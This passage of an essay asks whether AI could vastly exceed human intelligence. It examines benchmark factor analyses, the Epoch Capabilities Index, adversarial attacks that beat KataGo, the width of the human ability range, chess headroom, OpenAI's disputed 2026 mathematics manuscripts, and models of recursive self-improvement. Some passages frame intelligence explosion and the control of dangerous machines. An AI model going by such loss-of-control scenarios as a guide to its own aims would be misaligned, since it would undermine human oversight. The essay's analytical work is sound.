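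There are smaller factors below the main one. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found that one factor fits, but models that do well on a test of common sense do slightly worse than expected on a test designed to catch popular misconceptions. After Krakauer removed the main factor, scores in competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated, as were scores in school mathematics and programming, while the correlations between the two groups were mostly negative. He takes the negative correlations as a sign of specialization, but his method would produce much of this pattern anyway. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average, which leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model. That alone would produce an average correlation between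 benchmarks of around −0.25, and he found −0.24.

Krakauer also thinks the main factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent over the next six months, and 64 percent after that, when models trained to reason at length appeared. If this continued, a single number would describe each generation of AI less well than the last. However, the last group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change.

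A strong main factor shows that benchmarks tend to rank AI models in a similar order, so an overall score is a useful summary. But the calculation uses only differences between AI models, so it doesn't show how people compare with AI. Similarly, cars with stronger engines usually accelerate faster, tow more and reach a higher top speed, so one factor would account for most of the differences between cars. That factor wouldn't help anyone compare a car with a horse, which is slower on a road but can jump a fence.

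### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI models on a scale with distances is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to track progress over many years, which is hard with any one benchmark because new models soon get nearly everything right. They therefore assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty:

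score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50 percent.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3 (invented values), the formula gives GPT-4 a score of about 23 percent and GPT-5 about 88 percent. If the difficulty were 0, both would score over 99 percent. The same difference in capability produces a gap of more than 60 percentage points on the harder test and less than one on the easier test, so raw percentages are a poor measure of how far apart two models are in capability.

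A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

The scale's zero point and unit are conventions. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If they added 10 to every capability and difficulty, the predictions would stay the same. So GPT-5 is not 1.66 times as capable as GPT-4, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Differences are more meaningful, such as the step from GPT-4 to o1-mini being about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

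Ho and colleagues also convert these differences into the time people need for the tasks a model can do. In their data, one extra unit of capability goes with tasks that take people about 40 times as long, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to a factor of nearly 50. The fit is good but not perfect, and it gives "vastly" a definite meaning for the kinds of task it covers. For this purpose, the index improves on both IQ and the universal measure.

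All of this assumes that one number can capture a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They adopted the assumption because it was simple and worked better than one might expect. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

### Where a single scale breaks down

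The deviations are larger when people are placed on the same scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were AI models. With every benchmark included, average people ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which the formula rated as difficult because AI had done poorly on them, while the experts had mostly taken science tests. The lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get a sensible order. Missing data explains part of the problem, because most of the expert groups moved back above the average when the lab filled the gaps with its own estimates. But average people still ranked too high. The underlying problem is that different tasks are hard for people and for AI, and a scale that gives each task a single difficulty cannot represent that.

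One could measure several abilities separately and then combine the scores. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) does this with ten abilities, including planning, memory and coordination with others. Who is ahead depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose a machine scores 0.9 at mathematics and 0.1 at handling objects, and a person scores 0.4 at both. On an ordinary average, the machine leads 0.5 to 0.4. Chojecki prefers a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so penalizes uneven abilities. With equal weights, the person leads 0.4 to 0.3 on that measure. Either average is valid, and the choice depends on what someone wants to use the system for.

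A single scale can fail even within one game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to defend in time. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without help from a computer.

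Tseng and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences against such attacks: training KataGo on positions of this kind, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers got past all three.

KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo, so no rating can put the three in order, as in rock, paper, scissors. KataGo is still vastly better than people at ordinary Go, and for most purposes that is what matters. But someone who wanted to stop a dangerous machine would look for this kind of weakness, and an average over ordinary games would not reveal whether one existed.

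ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, was designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its tasks are small game-like environments in which the solver must work out the rules and goals by trial and error. People can solve all of them, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about half a percent, even though such models were already answering graduate-level science questions. Such a gap may not last, as o3's score on the first version showed.

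Scores can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can see and remember during it. Ho and colleagues note that the outside sources they took results from generally did not use the same harness for every model. Part of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from their harnesses, and any position on a scale reflects a model and its harness together.

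### Saying "vastly smarter" without a single scale

None of these attempts has produced one scale on which both people and machines have a meaningful position, so the first premise is unproven as stated. The universal measure is general, but nobody can use it. The Epoch index works best for AI models on technical tasks.

One can claim that AI will vastly exceed human intelligence without measuring intelligence on one scale. Nobody has a scale that covers both humans and chimpanzees, yet few people doubt that humans are far ahead. Chimpanzees may be better at remembering strings of digits, but humans are far better at the things that decide what happens to both species. Similarly, one could say that AI will be far better than the best human at every task that matters, without having to weigh mathematics against driving.

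A comparison still has to show how far ahead the machine is on each task. Go players measure a gap in skill by giving the weaker player extra stones at the start and seeing who wins. In research, the handicap could be time. A machine might get one day to work on a problem and the best specialist a year, with judges who don't know which answer is the machine's. If the machine still won, that would show a large lead without requiring a scale of intelligence. Its lead could also be compared with the human range. Suppose the best specialist needs ten times as long as the machine to match its work, and an ordinary professional needs only three times as long as the specialist to match hers. Then the machine is further above the best specialist than she is above the ordinary professional, at least on that task.

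The weak point is the phrase "every task that matters". The list of tasks has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise believers could drop whatever machines turn out to be bad at and sceptics could keep adding tasks. The list should also depend on the question. Someone worried about losing control of AI would include strategy, persuasion, engineering and scientific research, but might leave out driving. The human side should also be free to study the machine beforehand and look for weaknesses to exploit, because otherwise KataGo would pass. This version of the gap claim is more demanding than Musk's in one way, since a single important exception counts against it, but evidence could support or refute it.

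New tests could also show whether a single scale is good enough. Independent researchers would write tests that no developer had seen, including some that people find easy, and use an existing index to predict how both people and AI would do. If the predictions were about equally accurate for both, one scale would be adequate, and it could show whether AI vastly exceeds people. If people kept doing much better than predicted on new tests, as they did when ARC-AGI-3 came out, the two would have to be compared task by task, using the handicap contests. A machine that won those contests on every task on the list would be vastly smarter in the sense Musk's claim requires. If the best humans could still win at research or strategy on equal terms, he would have to weaken that claim.

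## How much room there is above the best humans

Yudkowsky's graph of the village idiot and Einstein combines the question of how wide the range of human ability is with the question of how much headroom there is above it. Answering one does not settle the other. A machine might go far beyond Einstein even if he was far above the village idiot, and if the two men were close together, both might still be near the limit of what is possible. The premise that the best humans are far from that limit concerns only headroom, but most of the evidence concerns the human range, because researchers can observe it.

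### The width of the human range

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it. It cites a 1957 study by Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. It also mentions a year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, when a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

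Its main evidence is how long AI took to get from the level of a weak human player to that of the best. If the village idiot and Einstein were very close in intelligence, a program that matched beginners might be expected to beat the champion soon afterwards. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that this took about 49 years in chess, from 1957 to 2006. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that it took more than 30 years in Go, ending in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years for draughts, or checkers. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates about 21 years for StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy video game, though only up to a high professional level.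 Whether AI has reached even that level depends on the rules of the match, because a program has an advantage if it may issue commands faster than a human hand can.

The figures for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that specialists diagnose from images of the back of the eye, are less clear. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but dates the two stages to 1996 and 2016, which are 20 years apart. AI Impacts (2020) found faster progress in image classification, which went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

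The number of years AI took to cross the human range is an imperfect measure of how wide that range is, because it also depends on how many people worked on the problem and how quickly computers improved in that time. Yudkowsky's graph was also about the design of brains, whereas a beginner at chess is mostly someone who has not practised. A few months of lessons would take her some way up the scale without changing her brain's design. AI Impacts adds that most of its examples are board games, which may be unusual.

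AI Impacts also gives a reason not to infer much from how much people differ in ability. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and some of them probably make brains work less well. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't show how hard the machine would be to improve. People would therefore differ a good deal in ability whether or not a smarter design was easy to find. AI Impacts says it does not address how far above the human level intelligence could reach.

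The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's graph convincing, and he tried to reconcile it with these figures in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He thought mutations explained why people differ, but not why those differences look so large next to the difference between an average person and a mouse.

Alexander suggested that people may use their brains very inefficiently for chess. He imagined a girl whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. To do her homework, she builds a very slow calculator out of the game's blocks. A weak chess player might be like her, while a grandmaster has found a way to use more of the machine. But this theory predicts a narrow human range for tasks that brains evolved to do, such as recognizing objects and moving around them. Driving is such a task, yet self-driving cars seemed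 to him to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alternatively, AI may spend little time at a human level of anything. It may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that only its average falls within the human range. The 1996 program for diabetic retinopathy, for example, caught 88 percent of cases, compared with an average of 82 percent for specialists, but it correctly cleared only 84 percent of healthy eyes, compared with their 95 percent. Alexander was surprised that the average landed in the human range so often. One of his readers, alexsloat, pointed out that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, and not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets. If so, the cases AI Impacts collected in which AI crossed the human range slowly are less typical than they look.

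Alexander was most drawn to the idea that the human range really is wide, because humans are so far above other animals. He illustrated this with a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI that improved steadily on this scale would spend most of its time between the village idiot and Einstein. But he noted a worrying implication. If evolution raised intelligence so much in the short time since humans and chimpanzees separated, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. A wide human range could therefore be evidence that there is a lot of room above the best humans. However, the numbers are invented, and Alexander also says that chess engines and self-driving cars have taken a lot of work to improve.

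In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded part of the point, agreeing that he had "underestimated this distance", at least partly out of youthful idealism. He added that the crossing had still taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He later explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but he did not retract anything he had said about the room above Einstein.

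In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated the range of human ability on the scale behind the Epoch index. On technical and scientific tests, the lab placed average people at 0.55, domain experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. By these figures, top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people. The whole range is nearly four times as wide as Ho and colleagues' estimate of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The lab projected that AI models would match the top performers around October 2027.

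The lab warns that most of its groups have only two to four scores. The top performers group has two, one from a leading player on a geography test and the other from a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad on a mathematics test. This is very little evidence for where the top of the human range lies.

The lab's follow-up, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single scale with four. By late August 2026, AI models had probably passed every human group in scientific knowledge, although the lab thinks this reflects their recall more than their ability to do science. They were about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and human experts still led on abstract puzzles. Only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists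 at everything. Even with that assumption, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. The human range seems to be wide on many tasks, but nobody has measured it well yet.

### How far chess engines are above people

Headroom is easiest to measure in chess, because players compete directly and nobody has to write down the right answers in advance. The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

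*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Here *d* is a player's rating minus her opponent's, and *E* is her expected score per game, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. Players with equal ratings expect 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 700 gives about 0.98.

The highest chess rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. According to AI Impacts, the best engine had a rating of 3558 in July 2020, 676 points higher. Engines have become stronger since, so 700 is a reasonable round figure for the lead. With that gap, Carlsen could expect to score about two points in 100 games, for instance from four draws and 96 losses.

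A beginner has a rating of around 800, so the human range in chess covers about 2,080 points. The engine's lead over Carlsen in 2020 was about a third of that. Engines also improved about as fast after they passed the best human as they had before. They gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, although the earliest ratings are rough estimates.

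These calculations treat human and engine ratings as one list, but the two are separate. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, and people by playing other people. Serious games between the two are now rare, so there is little evidence of how the lists line up. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. If engine ratings were 100 points too high relative to human ratings, the 676-point lead would really be 576, and the engine's expected score would fall from 0.98 to about 0.97. The engine would still be far ahead, but the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

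Draws can also hide how much better one top engine is than another. Suppose one engine never loses to another, beats it once in 20 games and draws the rest. Its average score is 0.525, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 17 points, even if it understands chess much better. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If they are right, even a perfect player could beat a strong engine only when the engine made a losing mistake, and strong engines make very few. Organizers of engine tournaments therefore often start games from lopsided positions, to make differences in strength show up in the results. Starting the engine with less material can do the same when it plays a person.

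A small rating lead over today's engines could mean either that there is little left to understand about chess or that further understanding rarely changes the result of a game. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound on chess performance. A limit must exist, because the game has a finite number of positions. No one knows how far below it engines are, but the best humans were clearly never close to it.

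### Where headroom ends

People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI could play it better. Draughts is harder, but its best player may also have been close to perfect. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games in a row with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title only because he then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that both players can force a draw from the starting position. A superintelligence could therefore never be sure of beating someone who had learned how to force a draw.

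Schaeffer's team "weakly" solved draughts, which means their solution covers perfect play from the start of the game but does not give the best move in every position that could arise after a mistake. AI Impacts notes that a program could still become better at beating players who make mistakes. Almost all human players do, so there is some room for improvement even in a game with a known solution. A program might win far more often against people while doing no better against Schaeffer's solution.

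Some tasks outside games leave no room for improvement on the best humans either. A person who halves the range with each question can find any whole number between 1 and a million in 20 yes-or-no questions. A superintelligence could not guarantee to do it in 19, because 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities.

### Learning from a superhuman player

When a machine surpasses the best humans, people may be able to learn some of what it has found. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in the program's internal calculations that corresponded to strategic ideas, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves for them, and tried new puzzles on the same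 ideas.

All four did better on the new puzzles. With so few participants, practice or luck might explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that at least part of AlphaZero's superhuman skill consists of ideas that people can understand, as Deutsch would predict. It doesn't show that people can learn most of AlphaZero's skill, because Schut and colleagues deliberately chose ideas that looked teachable. Even a grandmaster who understands a new idea will still calculate far fewer positions than the program.

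Professional chess players have been learning from engines for years. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) analyses 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argues that AI has improved human play instead of replacing it. AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's record rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs. The best human performance can therefore rise as AI improves, so anyone measuring the gap fairly has to state whether the humans trained with AI.

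### Mathematics in late 2026

Room for improvement above the best humans in chess does not guarantee similar room in research. Mathematics is a better test because nobody can list all the possible approaches to an open problem, but people can check a proof once someone has found it.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch introduced the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 percent of its problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Epoch also gave the model 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget, and it solved two.

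GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems, none of which people had solved. That puts the model ahead of what people had published, though perhaps not by much, since some of Erdős's problems remain open mainly because few people have tried them. The 66 failures don't show that the model is good only at problems people can solve, or that it is close to human level. A machine far better than any mathematician could still fail on most of a list of unsolved problems, especially on a limited budget.

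It can also be hard to tell whether a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had only found existing papers that the mathematician who maintains the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

OpenAI made much larger claims on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, produced mostly by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include an answer to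 a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

Many of the results still need checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI published about half the results without full verification. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts for errors within 24 hours of releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that affected the other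 two, and adds that OpenAI revised 14 more papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster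 and Levent Alpöge, also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. If the two mathematicians are right, the solution is weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

A correct proof can also establish less than its announcement suggests. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins modern particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory, and described this result as part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the official problem description doesn't allow such a weak existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the same blogger writes that the published assessments of the full proof mainly check that the Lean version matches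 the stated claims.

Even so, the 722 manuscripts are probably the strongest evidence so far that serious intellectual work has room above the best humans. If only the results with Lean proofs hold up, roughly 150 of the 372 would remain. If even a modest share of those answer questions that specialists had tried hard to settle, the best human mathematicians were well below the limit of what was possible, and a machine surpassed them with a few hours of computing per result.

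It is harder to say how far OpenAI's model surpassed the best humans. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and Sutherland wants it to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspect that the model came up with them. If so, it was much easier for the model to be the first to answer those questions, because nobody else had asked them.

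Some of the manuscripts are also nearly unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". A paper can be unreadable because its ideas are beyond people or because it is badly written. The AlphaZero study suggests a way to find out which, by selecting the ideas that look new, explaining them with examples, and testing whether specialists can then use them on problems they have not seen.

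### What a test of a large lead would need

Most tests of AI cannot show a large lead over people, because people supply the answers. The lab's follow-up reports that experts score 81 percent on one science benchmark and a model scores 95, so the model can gain at most five more points, however much it improves. These tests also include only questions with known answers, which excludes most problems that only a superhuman system could solve.

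The answers may also be wrong. In the studies of diabetic retinopathy, the correct diagnosis was whatever a group of specialists agreed on, so a program would lose marks for detecting an early sign of disease they had all missed. On one finance benchmark the lab used, human experts agreed with each other only about 80 percent of the time. If a model agreed with them no more often than that, we couldn't tell from its score whether it was making mistakes or was more accurate than the experts.

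Tests based on how long people take have a limit too. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. It calls this the model's time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If one model could do work that takes a person a week and another could do work that takes a year, METR could say only that both had time horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks would raise the limit, but someone would have to pay skilled people to complete them, and there is no human completion time for a problem that no human has solved.

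A better test would judge results by something other than human opinion. In mathematics, a proof checker could do this if people first agreed on the formal statements. Strategy could be tested through direct contests, as in chess, and engineering through measurements, such as how fast a program runs or how much weight a bridge of a given cost can carry. One benchmark, GSO-Bench, already tests how well models can make software run faster and compares the results with those of expert developers. Such a test could show a lead of any size if it reported how many times faster the model's version was, not just whether it matched the expert's.

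A time handicap would work here too, as long as the organizers published every failure. In mathematics, for example, they could give 200 open problems to the model for a day and to teams of specialists for a year. If the model solved 40 and the specialists solved five, the model would have a large lead in that field. If the specialists solved more, the organizers could give the model more time and measure how long it took to catch up.

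This would measure a particular machine's lead, but not the headroom above it. Measuring that requires calculating the best possible performance. If the best program humans have written for a task takes ten seconds and a proof shows that no program can take less than eight, even a superintelligence can save only two seconds. If the proven minimum is a hundredth of a second, a program a thousand times faster may be possible, but nobody will know until someone writes it. Such limits are known for some narrow problems in computing. For scientific research, strategy and persuasion, the only way to find out how much headroom there is may be to build better systems and see how well they perform.

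## Whether AI would keep improving far past human level

The possibility of intelligence far above the best humans matters only if AI keeps improving after it reaches human level. I. J. Good expected it to, because a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He thought an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow.

Good's argument works for one step, but he gave no reason to expect the steps to stay large. If people have built the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, it can probably improve on itself. But that improvement might be tiny, and the next one might be harder to make.

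### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers made Good's argument precise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
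2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, meaning AI far beyond human level. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He also assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

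He supports the premise that there will be AI partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so he thinks they should be able to do it much faster. He admits that someone could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck.

Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on whether the method used to build it can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproduction, and an exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers thought machine learning was different, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train the system further. Developers have since done both many times, so his premise looks stronger now than in 2010.

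The step from AI+ to AI++ is the hardest to defend. Chalmers bases it on his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, and each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, a machine at human level would need 49 generations of successors to reach AI++.

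Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence in one generation might lead to only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Good's premise would hold for every generation without producing a vast gap, because each machine would be more intelligent than the one before but none would exceed the starting level by more than about 21 percent.

Nobody has a scale that could show one system to be 10 percent more intelligent than another. Chalmers therefore restates the argument in terms of specific abilities instead of intelligence. His version needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. The second ability will increase greatly only if it depends on the first, and he notes that this link is more plausible for doing science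 than for being happy.

### Why the improvements might shrink

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that Chalmers gives too little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's main evidence is that Turing was only fairly slightly better at design than an average person, yet this led to a computer rather than nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are fair, and they leave the thesis with very little evidence.

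Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He warns against projecting rapid growth forward, citing a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population becomes infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect a peak of around 11 billion.

One reason to expect a similar slowdown in AI is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept doubling the power of its chips only by putting far more money and people into research.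 Thorstad argues that AI researchers would have the same trouble, because the problems themselves are harder, no matter who works on them.

He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up only nine tenths of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for much longer.

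Finally, Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine with a thousand times the computing power would be a thousand times more intelligent. But linear gains can add up to a vast lead, as they did in chess, where engines kept improving steadily after passing the best human.

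The chip industry also supports Thorstad's argument less than it first appears to. Over those 43 years, research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip power doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of chip power, even though ideas were getting harder to find. The effort included spending on equipment, so researchers alone would have achieved less. Still, if better chips could have done the research, each generation would have supplied far more extra effort than the next one required.

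Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of an intelligence explosion already build diminishing research productivity into their models. They need to show that the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty.

### When research effort grows faster than the difficulty

Economists who study AI progress usually describe this race with a number called *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. One way to measure software quality is by efficiency, so software of twice the quality does the same work with half the computing power.

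Suppose that AI does all AI research and that the number of computers is fixed. When software quality doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, because the easier ideas have gone. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the value of *r* makes an enormous difference:

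| *r* | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5 and 6 months |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 12, 24 and 48 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. When *r* is 2, the eleventh doubling requires 32 times as much research as the first, but there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes about 11 days. Thorstad is right that a small loss of productivity compounds over many cycles, but the workforce also grows over those cycles. When *r* is 0.5, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and the first ten doublings take over a thousand years.

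The accelerating case can't continue forever. With *r* at 2, the doublings would get so short that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. No program can run on zero computing power, so the remaining improvements must eventually become too small or too hard to find. *r* must then fall below 1, though nobody knows how far off that point is.

The time each round of improvement takes also limits growth. Thorstad reports that in a model of Bostrom's, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, then becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that infinite growth in a finite time is impossible unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. If every new system took three months to train, there could be only four rounds a year, and AI's capabilities would still be finite at the end of the year, however large each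 improvement was. AI could still improve faster than exponentially, for instance by doubling in one round, tripling in the next and quadrupling in the third.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-known recent estimates of *r*. Hinton, his fellow deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among its co-authors. The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at that level after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else held progress back, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

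That projection depends on the estimates of *r*, which are very uncertain. Two of the three 90 percent intervals include values below 1, and one goes down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, so they may have missed work in neighbouring areas. Computing power also grew quickly over the period they studied. If it caused some of the gains that they attribute to researchers, *r* would be lower with a fixed number of computers. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including those would probably raise *r*.

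The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast. That seems optimistic because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers often duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years instead of a year and a half. So the timing depends little on this assumption and mostly on whether *r* is above 1 and stays there for long enough. In this scenario, software quality would have to double about nine times, making it roughly 500 times better.

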